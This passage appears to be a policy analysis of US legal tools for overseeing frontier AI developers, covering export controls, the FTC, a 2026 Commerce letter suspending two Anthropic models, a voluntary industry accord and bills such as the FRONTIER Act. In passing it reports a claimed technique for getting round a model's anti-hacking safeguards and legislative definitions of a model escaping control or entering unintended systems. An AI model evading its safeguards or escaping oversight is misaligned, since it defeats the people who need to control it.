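The institute put the Defense Production Act first. Congress passed the act during the Korean War, and section 705 lets the president obtain information from companies by regulation or subpoena. President Biden relied on the act in a 2023 executive order that required developers of powerful models to report on their training, their security and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Section 705 only lets the government collect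 information, and filing a report does not delay a model's release. Open-ended reporting was also unusual, because agencies had mostly used section 705 for one-off industry surveys, the last of which on AI dated from 1994, but the institute considered the main legal objections to it weak.

Other parts of the act go further. The president can order companies to put certain contracts first and can allocate materials, services and facilities for the national defence. In theory, the government could give scarce computer chips only to developers that met its safety conditions, or order other developers to work on something less dangerous. But no president has used the allocation power since the Cold War. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the government used priority orders to speed up production of masks and ventilators, a much more limited step than restricting an industry's main product.

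Section 708, a milder power, protects companies from antitrust suits when they cooperate under a voluntary agreement that the president has approved, so rival developers could agree on common safety rules or even a pause. Congress renewed the act for six years in 2019, so any system built on it would depend on further renewals.

The Commerce Department's export control list has more than 3,000 items that companies need a licence to export, at least to some countries. Showing a controlled item to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export. Commerce can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public comment. It sent one to the chipmaker Nvidia in August 2022 to control sales of certain chips to China and Russia.

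Export rules do not cover sales to Americans in the United States. They also generally exempt software that its owner has made freely available to everyone, so they barely restrict a developer that publishes its model's weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Ending that exemption would raise a free speech problem, since courts in the 1990s struck down export rules against publishing encryption software. The institute thought that a ban on publishing weights might be easier to defend, because weights instruct a machine and people cannot read them.

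The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president regulate or prohibit dealings that involve a foreign country or national, after declaring an emergency that arises at least in substantial part abroad. The government could use it to make American developers pass a safety evaluation before selling subscriptions overseas. The act exempts "informational materials", and it is unclear whether model weights qualify. The Communications Act of 1934 also gives the president an emergency power to close or seize certain devices that emit electromagnetic radiation and could serve as navigational aids. A lawyer could argue that this includes the computers in a data centre, but no president has used the power and the institute did not expect one to use it here.

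The government can also attach conditions to its money. Courts let the president set terms for federal contracts if those terms have a reasonably close connection to economical purchasing. A contract clause could forbid suppliers to release a powerful model without a safety review or to do business with developers that skip one. That would amount to a licensing requirement for every company that wants federal work, though a developer could avoid it by giving up the work. The president has less freedom over grants, because the power to attach conditions to them belongs mainly to Congress.

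### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC has the power that most resembles the CFPB's. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in nearly all industries. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them.

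The word "likely" is useful for frontier models because it allows the FTC to act before an injury occurs. The FTC has also brought cases against companies whose products helped others deceive consumers. Its series of data-security lawsuits shows how it might proceed. In those suits, it argued that the ban on unfair practices required companies to take reasonable steps to protect customers' data, although no statute said so in those words. Most of the companies settled and agreed to specified security measures and outside audits.

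The institute thought the FTC could do the same to developers that ignored good safety practice, and so build something like a licensing regime case by case. Earnest's settlement with Massachusetts came under a state law of the type the FTC would use in those cases. Section 6(b) also lets the FTC demand confidential business information for a study without accusing anyone of wrongdoing.

Section 5 of the FTC Act protects consumers, so the FTC could easily use it against a developer that advertised safeguards it did not have. It would be hard to use against a developer whose honestly described model helped someone build a weapon, and the FTC has no experience with weapons. In 2024 the institute saw little sign that the agency wanted to take on this work.

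The rest of the survey covers powers that would help only in limited cases. A federal committee can recommend that the president block foreign investment in American companies, but this doesn't help when the owners are American. Statutes on biological and chemical weapons and on atomic energy might apply to some uses of a model.

The institute's overall answer was "no". It judged that a robust system "would almost certainly require new legislation", and added that presidents should not normally create a licensing regime for an important new technology without Congress. This conclusion is limited because the institute was testing for licensing at every stage, from chips to release. A government could stop a particular model with much narrower powers, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026 using the second power on the list.

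### Eighteen days in June

On 2 June the president signed the order that set up voluntary testing of frontier models. Developers could give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to selected partners. The order states that nothing in its part on testing authorises mandatory licensing of new models.

Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that the letter required a licence to export or transfer either model, including to any foreign person anywhere in the world. That covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone, and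 the export control also cut off Americans at home.

Press reports traced the letter to a US company, which had told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards against hacking. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had seen only a narrow technique, essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It said the flaws were minor and already known, and that other companies' public models could find them too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but the government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders could not check either version. The letter became public only when Bloomberg printed it on 16 June.

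Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that Commerce sends "is informed" letters fairly regularly, mostly about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The breadth of the Anthropic letter was unprecedented, because earlier letters had concerned particular buyers and this one covered every foreigner.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The first, section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second is a regulation on exports that might end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, including Russia and China. Neither fits well, for several reasons:

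- The second ground concerns named countries, but the letter applied equally to a Canadian accountant. It also did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible.
- An export inside the United States has to involve the "release" of technology or source code to a foreigner. A user sends a question and gets an answer, and never sees the weights. In three published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had treated remote access to software as no export at all.
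- Congress was considering a bill to let Commerce control remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked the power.

Commerce's best reply is that access gives away the technology itself, because a rival can copy much of a model's ability by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* draws a close parallel with ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the export rules do not treat showing a foreigner the finished program as an export. If the possibility of reconstruction doesn't make that an export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a model one. The same essay considers the emergency powers act a still weaker basis for the order, because the act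 exempts informational materials.

No court is known to have settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the letter set aside. On 18 June, a separate letter to Lutnick from the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) had described the action as what appeared to be a significant new use of export controls.

Commerce then backed down in two steps. On 26 June, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 after deciding that there were adequate safeguards against the model falling into the wrong hands. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models. In return, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026), Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and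 deal with them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick wrote that he could bring the controls back if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises.

That outcome resembles the FDIC's consent order with Cross River Bank, except that other banks could read that order's terms. Anthropic's competitors learned that Commerce could withdraw a model overnight, but not how good a safeguard had to be to prevent it. Because the controls have ended, a court may also have little reason to decide whether Commerce had the power to impose them, so the department could use the same theory again.

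### The request to OpenAI

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked but did not order OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to government-approved partners. They made the request because the model's abilities were close to those of Mythos. According to Axios, this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

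OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. In a statement quoted in The National (2026), it called this a "short-term step" towards a wider release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body inside the Commerce Department, ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The company then announced a public launch for 9 July.

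News reports described this as government clearance. A White House official objected in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that developers decide when to release their models. That seems legally correct, since there was no licensing rule to stop OpenAI from launching in June. But OpenAI was deciding how to respond two weeks after Commerce had forced a competitor's models off the market, and Lutnick himself spoke to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about the launch. Altman told staff that a staggered release was not the company's preferred long-term approach.

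Axios's source said that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models. A developer may also have its own reasons to let defenders use a model first, so a threat alone is too simple an explanation for OpenAI's cooperation. Still, a voluntary process works differently when the department that runs the tests can also send an "is informed" letter. Bank supervisors had a similar advantage under SR 11-7, which banks followed although it was not binding.

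### What financial authorities can do about hacking

Banks are obvious targets for an attacker with a capable model, and the June order gave the Treasury a leading role in the response. The Treasury had 30 days to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and decide which to repair first. The order also told the federal cybersecurity agency to help community banks and others get security tools and, where appropriate, access to frontier models.

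If a bank's engineers can use a new model some weeks before the public, they may be able to fix flaws before attackers can use the model to find them. The partial exemption for Mythos 5 had the same aim. According to Mayer Brown, Anthropic announced that the government had approved the model's use by US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Small banks probably gain less from early access, because they mostly run software they bought and have to wait for the supplier to fix it.

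The clearinghouse binds neither side, since the order describes it as a voluntary collaboration. Bank supervisors have more power over banks. If a bank leaves known security flaws open, its supervisor can treat that as an unsafe practice and order a change. The supervisor's power over the bank's suppliers does not help if the developer's customer is the attacker rather than the bank. The supervisor can then make the bank fix its flaws faster but cannot make the developer withhold the model.

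The Treasury does have one power that could bind a developer directly. Its Office of Foreign Assets Control runs economic sanctions under the emergency powers act, and its sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. The office could perhaps forbid a developer to serve particular foreign customers. Harvard Law Review points out that it would have to contend with the exemption for informational materials, and that it has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter. Such a ban would also do nothing about criminals inside the United States. Klarman and Conner's proposal for Federal Reserve supervision of the big cloud providers would not reach a developer that only rents their computers.

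### The September Accord

On 29 September the president and leaders of six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX), signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the signatories. The two-page text describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models. At a meeting in early December the companies agreed on dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out. The layers look much like a bank's controls on its models:

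| Layer in the Accord | Date agreed in December | Nearest equivalent in banking |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on a model's abilities and behaviour, during training and after release | Roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | Development standards and monitoring |
| Internal team that checks whether the controls work | 31 December 2026 | Validation by staff who did not build the model |
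| Independent outside auditor or evaluator | Hired by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing | The outside reviewer in Cross River's consent order |
| Independent committee of the board | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 | Board oversight of model risk |

This is broader than the June order, which focuses on hacking. The first layer includes biological and chemical risks, and whether a model enters computer systems its developer did not intend it to. Outside auditors could play the role of examiners for frontier developers if they have enough access.

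The companies will hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor who starts in January may have to assess controls against a roadmap. In the Cross River case, the FDIC had to find the outside reviewer acceptable, and the commitments that Stan lists contain no such condition. They also let each company set its own internal standards, as the card lenders did, but without an examiner to enforce them.

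The Accord creates no new regulatory requirement. Mascellino reports that the president called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. In *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, Robles (2026) reports that Vice President Vance also presented the Accord as a way to work with the industry instead of regulating it. The signatories accepted in the text that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

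Speed is a fair argument for the voluntary route. Regulators took fourteen years to issue the rule on home valuation models, while the companies went from signing to setting dates in just over two months. It is too early to tell whether the companies will meet those dates.

### The five tests applied to developers

The June letter shows that existing law can reach developers. Commerce took a product off the world market in an evening, while the CFPB could monitor Upstart's model only for as long as Upstart agreed. But Commerce's power depended on the product having foreign users. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, it could have complied in full and kept serving Americans. Export controls mostly don't reach developers that publish their weights. The FTC can act domestically and in any industry, but only if a consumer has been deceived or injured.

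By May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had voluntary agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate models before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Credit examiners have less access, since they usually see a model only after a lender has started using it. But the center's access depends on the developers' consent, as it did with Upstart. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act is the obvious way to compel information, if Congress keeps the act in force and a president chooses to use it.

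The lack of a precise standard is the most serious failure. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide which models the testing framework covers. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the public and much of the industry still did not know the thresholds, the models included or the trusted partners, and that only a handful of companies had attended the briefing. Large developers can ask the government whether their models are covered, but small ones may find it hard to plan, and some fear that rules worked out with the largest firms will favour those firms. The benchmark also measures only hacking ability, so it would not flag a model that was very good at designing pathogens but unremarkable at hacking.

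There is also no public measure of how well safeguards must hold up, which Anthropic and Commerce disagreed about. Anthropic argued that no developer can yet make a model's safeguards fully resistant to tricks, so withdrawing a model over one narrow trick would, if applied to everyone, stop nearly all new releases. Lenders had a similar complaint about fairer models, but they could read the statute and Regulation B to find out what an examiner would ask.

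The government's expertise is harder to judge from outside. Its evaluators can test a finished model, and they tested GPT-5.6 in about two weeks with the developer's help. But they can't build an alternative model, which the CFPB's exam teams did when they examined the card lenders. Training a frontier model takes resources that few companies have, so an evaluator who thinks a safer version is possible has no easy way to prove it.

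All of these measures can easily be ended. Commerce's controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days, though the department can restore them with another letter. A future president can revoke the June order as easily as Trump revoked Biden's, and companies can leave the Accord without breaking any rule.

The FTC Act might give the Accord some legal weight. If a company tells the public that an outside auditor checks its models and no auditor does, the FTC could argue that the company has deceived its customers. That would make a moral promise enforceable without a new statute, at least for whatever the company had advertised. But the FTC would have to choose to bring the case, and since the Supreme Court's June ruling the president can dismiss commissioners whose choices he dislikes.

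## Does frontier AI need a new statute, a new agency or both?

A new statute and a new agency are separate choices, though AI policy proposals often combine them. A statute creates duties, such as testing a model before release, and an agency, old or new, enforces them. In credit law, the agency and the duties have changed separately. In 2011 the power to write Regulation B passed from the Federal Reserve Board to the new CFPB, but lenders' duties stayed the same. In 2026 the CFPB, which still had that power, removed disparate impact from the regulation.

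Congress would also have to decide what the duties attach to: particular uses of AI, particular models, or the companies that build them.

### Four answers

The White House's March framework, which opposed any new federal rulemaking body for AI, comes closest to relying on existing regulators alone. The best argument for this position is that harm usually happens when somebody uses a model, and the laws on credit, fraud and hacking already apply to users. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of Governor Gavin Newsom, partly supports it. The report recommends a system for reporting harm from AI after its release. Existing regulators could then deal with many of the reported problems, and a review of their authority would show where they need new powers. But the system works only if companies report incidents, and frontier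 developers' reporting to the federal government is currently voluntary.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, favours new duties overseen by an existing agency. The committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write enforceable safety standards. Developers could not release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that it met them. NIST is part of the Commerce Department and houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests frontier models, so it could start sooner than a new agency with no staff.

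Others would create a new agency as well. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that he would set one up to license the most capable models. A separate agency could bring scarce experts together, and frontier safety would be its main job. The Commerce Department, by contrast, also promotes American exports, so a secretary who delays a model may be working against that goal.

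*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, proposes regulating large AI developers as companies, much as the law regulates banks and insurers. It leaves open who should enforce the rules.

Other governments have tried two of these approaches. The United Kingdom has no general AI statute and asks existing regulators to apply shared principles in their own fields. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models, but developers take part voluntarily. The European Union passed the AI Act in 2024 and made the European Commission responsible for enforcing its rules on general-purpose models. Although the Commission already existed, its enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026, two years after the act took effect. It can now evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover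 or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Regulating the company

Bank supervision shows what a company-level rule looks like. The OCC supervises the bank rather than approving each credit model, and the bank's controls have to work for whatever model it adopts next.

Ball and Ramakrishnan reached this position mainly by criticising the alternative, a rule that applies to any model trained with more than a set amount of computing. The usual threshold is 10^26 operations, or individual calculations, and a California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 used it. No research showed that models above the threshold were especially dangerous, and the bill's supporters mostly defended the number as a rough way to catch the next generation of models.

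Developers soon found other ways to improve their models. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, improved on earlier models by working longer on each question. Its smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics and almost certainly fell below the threshold. If a developer trains a large model with 2 × 10^26 operations and then uses its answers to train a small one with 3 × 10^25, the small model may be nearly as good at finding security holes, even though its training used less than a third of the threshold. A company-level rule would cover both models because the same company built them.

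The computing used to train a model is also hard to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include computing used to generate artificial training data or to repeat a failed run. Counting would be even harder for a model that keeps learning after its release. Whatever the answers, companies have a way to stay just below the threshold, and regulators have a reason to audit how companies trained their models.

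Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest using a company's annual spending on AI research or computing instead. That would cover perhaps five to ten American companies. It would also cover activities that tests of a finished model can't assess, such as how a developer protects its research secrets or watches for sabotage by its own staff. They think the main purpose of regulation, at least for now, is to give the government and the public better evidence about the risks.

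The lending record supports part of this argument. Upstart updated its model too often for a no-action letter built around one version. SR 11-7, by contrast, called for an inventory, a validator and monitoring at every bank, and banks could apply these to new kinds of model for fifteen years. But banks also have charters and resident examiners, and a spending threshold provides neither. It would also miss a small company that cheaply modified a published model into something dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that rules on models and uses still have a role.

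They also dispute that relying on sector regulators is the less burdensome option. Rules on use fall on every hospital, lender and employer that adopts AI, and the cost of compliance can deter them from adopting it.

### The proposals in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as a discussion draft on 4 June. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the 269-page text would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reports that the draft would also write existing programmes into law. One is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation,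 which has its own section in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026).

Seven weeks later the same sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Its text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), combines a computing threshold with company-level ones. Each tier adds to the duties of the one before:

| Developer | Who qualifies | Added duties |
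|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Trained a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register |
| Very large | Over three years, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Submit to continuing assessment by a licensed independent verifier |

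The verifier would be a private organisation licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would report at least every six months on whether the developer's precautions were adequate. The annual auditor has the simpler task of checking whether the developer followed its own framework. Lending regulators rarely drew that distinction in public, although a lender can follow its written policy and still have a bad policy.

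Majority Leader John Thune and Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar are negotiating a separate bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that their bill would impose a duty of care, requiring companies to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The senators disagreed mainly over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts, while Cruz has spoken of "independent judges".

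| Proposal | Main duty | Enforcer | Power to stop a release | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June draft | Public safety frameworks | Existing Commerce center, with state attorneys general | None reported | Blocks laws on model development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Reports, audits and independent verification, by size of developer | New under secretary; federal and state attorneys general | Commerce Secretary, for an imminent catastrophic risk | Blocks rules for developers on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports, with no end date |
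| Senate draft, September | Duty of care | Under negotiation | Government could block a model; the company could sue | Overrides state AI laws |
| Cantwell framework, October | Meet NIST standards | Undecided | No release before an independent audit | Not among its six principles |

Another bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, S. 2938, would create a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that the senators pressed for a vote on it in September, arguing that industry-led evaluations were not enough. It also mentions a House bill that would require AI systems to have a human-controlled kill switch.

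None of these proposals is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists only the bill's introduction on 23 July, as H.R. 9925, and its referral to two House committees. As of mid-September, the Senate negotiators had not published a text. Cantwell is not part of their talks, and Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that her framework includes no legislative language. In June the House Science Committee did approve a modest measure, a separate Obernolte bill to put the Commerce center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). When the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its unfinished bills will lapse.

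### The June shutdown under the FRONTIER Act

In June, the Commerce Department forced two Anthropic models off the market for 18 days with an unpublished letter based on export rules. The FRONTIER Act would explicitly authorize the Commerce Secretary to suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without real human oversight, or escaping control.

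An order would go through several steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too immediate.
2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to decide. The Secretary must share the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it.
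3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days, or sooner if the Secretary replaces it or has ruled on the hearing.
4. A final order needs a written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only with a new finding, and the developer can challenge it in federal court in Washington.

Anthropic would have been better off in some respects. The order would have had to describe the danger, any corrective action that would remove it and the conditions for ending the restriction. Congress would have received a copy within three days.

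But the company could not have gone to court in time. Under the bill, courts may not review a provisional order until a final one replaces it, except on a claim that the law is unconstitutional. The whole June episode would have fallen within the period of one provisional order, and the controls would have ended before the deadline for a decision on a hearing. The sponsors' reason for this limit is that a judge's stay could let a dangerous model back onto the market during the critical days. Still, a secretary could remove a competitor's product for up to six weeks based on a preliminary view of the evidence.

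The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. It might still allow another letter like the one in June, because Commerce cited foreign military intelligence services, not a catastrophe as the bill defines it. A company challenging such a letter under this provision would have to persuade a court that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason for it.

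### What happens to state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed their own frontier AI laws, and California and New York gave the work to existing departments. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office. New York's RAISE Act creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which investigated the Apple Card. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that Illinois passed its bill, SB 315, shortly before the June draft appeared.

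The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause targets all three, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). It would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, and incident reporting. States could still regulate how companies use AI, protect children and enforce general laws, so the warehouse worker's rights under a state credit law would not change.

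Supporters of a single national rule point to the cost of complying with many. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the sponsors describe the bill as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a response to Cantwell, the Cato Institute's Londono (2026) accepts that a federal framework could help consumers and industry, but only if it unifies the rules by overriding state law. He thinks differing state rules proved costly and confusing for earlier digital technologies. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that states could measure training compute differently, so the same model could be covered in one state and exempt in another.

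Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants stricter AI rules, objected to the June draft. Its president, Brad Carson, told Roll Call that preemption would be a "generational mistake" because it would turn the present minimum into a maximum. The FRONTIER Act's preemption provision is narrower, and some critics of the draft welcomed the change. Capitol Releases quotes Nat Purser of AVERI, a research institute that promotes independent auditing of AI, calling the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says a federal law should displace state laws on frontier AI only if it has mandatory, government-set standards and independent checks.

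The lending record supports ARI on this point. After the CFPB abandoned disparate impact, applicants for unsecured loans still had whatever protection their states gave them, and Massachusetts could still bring its case against Earnest. If Congress had barred states from regulating discrimination in credit, the federal reversal would have removed that protection everywhere. As a compromise, preemption could take effect only once the federal rules are in force, and end if the government withdraws them. The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause has no such condition, so states could lose their laws on the day of enactment, a year or more before the Act required large developers to publish a safety framework.

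### Would these designs have avoided lending's problems?

The CFPB took too long to review a model that kept changing. Upstart waited 44 days for a decision on new variables and then gave up its no-action letter. The FRONTIER Act would avoid that queue because a developer could release a new version without anyone's approval. If a verifier concluded that its last favourable assessment no longer held, it would have seven days to tell the Under Secretary. But the public might already have the model by then. Unlike a wrongly refused loan, for which a lender can compensate the applicant, the release of instructions for making a pathogen cannot be undone.

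Cantwell's framework does the opposite. If an audit took 44 days and a developer finished a major model every eight weeks, each model would reach the public only 12 days before its successor was ready for audit. Unlike Upstart, the developer could not leave the scheme. NIST could shorten the wait by approving plans for expected changes in advance, as the FDA does, and keeping full audits for models with new abilities.

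Lending regulators also never said how accurate a reason or how fair a model had to be. The FRONTIER Act does state a test. A developer's precautions are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of each. Suppose a verifier expects a model to bring $20 billion in benefits and sees a 1 per cent chance of a disaster that would cost $1 trillion:

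0.01 × $1,000 billion = $10 billion

If the chance of disaster is 1 per cent, the expected loss is $10 billion, which is smaller than the benefits, so the model passes. At 3 per cent, the expected loss is $30 billion and the model fails. A verifier has no record of past disasters from which to tell which probability is right. The developer could also make the model pass at either probability by forecasting $40 billion in benefits.

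Under the bill, each organisation applying to be a verifier proposes its own benchmarks and methods, and the Under Secretary decides whether they are adequate. Different verifiers could therefore set different tolerances, as Upstart and its monitor did, and a developer could hire the more lenient one. The bill requires verifiers to be independent of the industry, and a verifier can lose its licence if the models it approved prove unsafe. But licensed verifiers could not be sued over a catastrophe for carelessness, only for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Cantwell's measurable government standards would come closer to what lenders and advocates both asked the CFPB for, but they would depend on NIST agreeing on numbers that no agency has yet published.

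Enforcement over credit models was mostly confidential, and the FRONTIER Act would clearly improve on that. Very large developers would have to publish a summary of each assessment and a redacted copy within 30 days, so rivals and researchers would learn some of what the verifier found. Most violations would carry penalties of up to $1 million a day. That would be a substantial penalty for a company that only just qualified as very large, since revenue of $5 billion over three years is about $4.6 million a day. A much bigger company might treat it as a cost of business.

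Employees would be the most likely source of information about a hidden incident. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online essay on the FRONTIER Act, points out that the bill dropped the June draft's whistleblower protections. A worker could report confidentially to the Under Secretary, but nothing in the bill would stop the company from firing her for it.

State attorneys general could sue under the federal act, which would provide some protection if the administration failed to enforce it. They would first have to opt in under procedures that the Under Secretary "may" write. If the Under Secretary never wrote them, a developer could argue that no state had validly opted in. Congress could fix this by writing the states' right to sue directly into the act. A federal lawsuit over the same violations would also block or suspend a state's lawsuit.

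The agencies' guidance on credit models was also easy to withdraw. The FRONTIER Act's duties to publish reports and safety frameworks would bind developers directly, with dates in the statute, as ECOA binds lenders to give reasons. The duty to get independent assessments would be less secure, because very large developers would not have to hire a verifier until a year after the Under Secretary licensed one with the capacity to take the work. If the Under Secretary licensed nobody, the duty would never begin, even without a repeal.

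The thresholds have a similar weakness. The Under Secretary could raise them through ordinary rulemaking to cover fewer companies, but only Congress could lower them to cover smaller but dangerous models. Given how o1-mini compared with much larger models, it seems that lowering the thresholds should be easier than raising them.

### Starved, captured or outpaced

A new agency could fail even with a good statute, most easily for lack of money. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that a single line in the definitions creates the Under Secretary's post. The June draft had authorised $100 million a year for the Commerce center from 2027 to 2029 and let it pay technical experts above the normal government scale. The FRONTIER Act has no equivalent provisions, and the fees it would collect from developers cover only the cost of registering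 them. The new office would still have to write rules within 180 days on safety frameworks, on verifiers and on what counts as a significant change to a model.

The post describes the existing center as short of resources and talent, and notes that Chris Fall and Paul Christiano had recently left. These problems weaken the argument that an existing body can always start sooner.

Any body that oversees only five or ten firms risks capture, meaning that it comes to serve the companies it regulates. Most people who understand frontier models work for those firms or hope to. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary without the Senate vote that the department's other under secretaries need, so a secretary who wanted little oversight could choose someone lenient. Private verifiers would not solve this, because the developers would pay them. ARI argues that the government should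 do the independent checking at first, since a market of verifiers does not yet exist, and hand it over gradually only if a healthy one develops. Under the FRONTIER Act, private firms would do the verification from the start, though GAO would report every year on how independent they are.

A regulator can also fall behind the technology it oversees, as the bank regulators did with generative AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that even a competent regulator would struggle if it had to keep redefining which models count as frontier. They propose regulating the company instead, so the regulator can follow the same five or ten firms as the models change.

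Existing agencies face these dangers too, so they are weak reasons to prefer an existing agency to a new one. The CFPB's record is better evidence. Congress created it in 2010 as a new agency with one main job and its own funding, and it did the most ambitious work on credit models of any financial regulator. In 2025 Congress cut its funding limit by nearly half, and its new leaders closed the parts of its examinations that relied on disparate impact. The bank regulators were older and less exposed to partisan dispute, but neither they nor the CFPB ever told lenders how to test an explanation or when to adopt a fairer model. A new agency seems likely to try more and attract more opposition than an existing one, and neither is guaranteed to finish the work.

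The case for a statute is stronger than the case for an agency. Only Congress can make developers report incidents and accept outside checks under rules that a president cannot cancel by order, and only Congress can replace Commerce's contested use of export controls with a power that has defined limits. Neither step requires a separate agency. An office inside Commerce could enforce the FRONTIER Act's duties if Congress funded it and protected its staff, while an independent agency without funding or staff protections would have little effect on the companies it oversaw.
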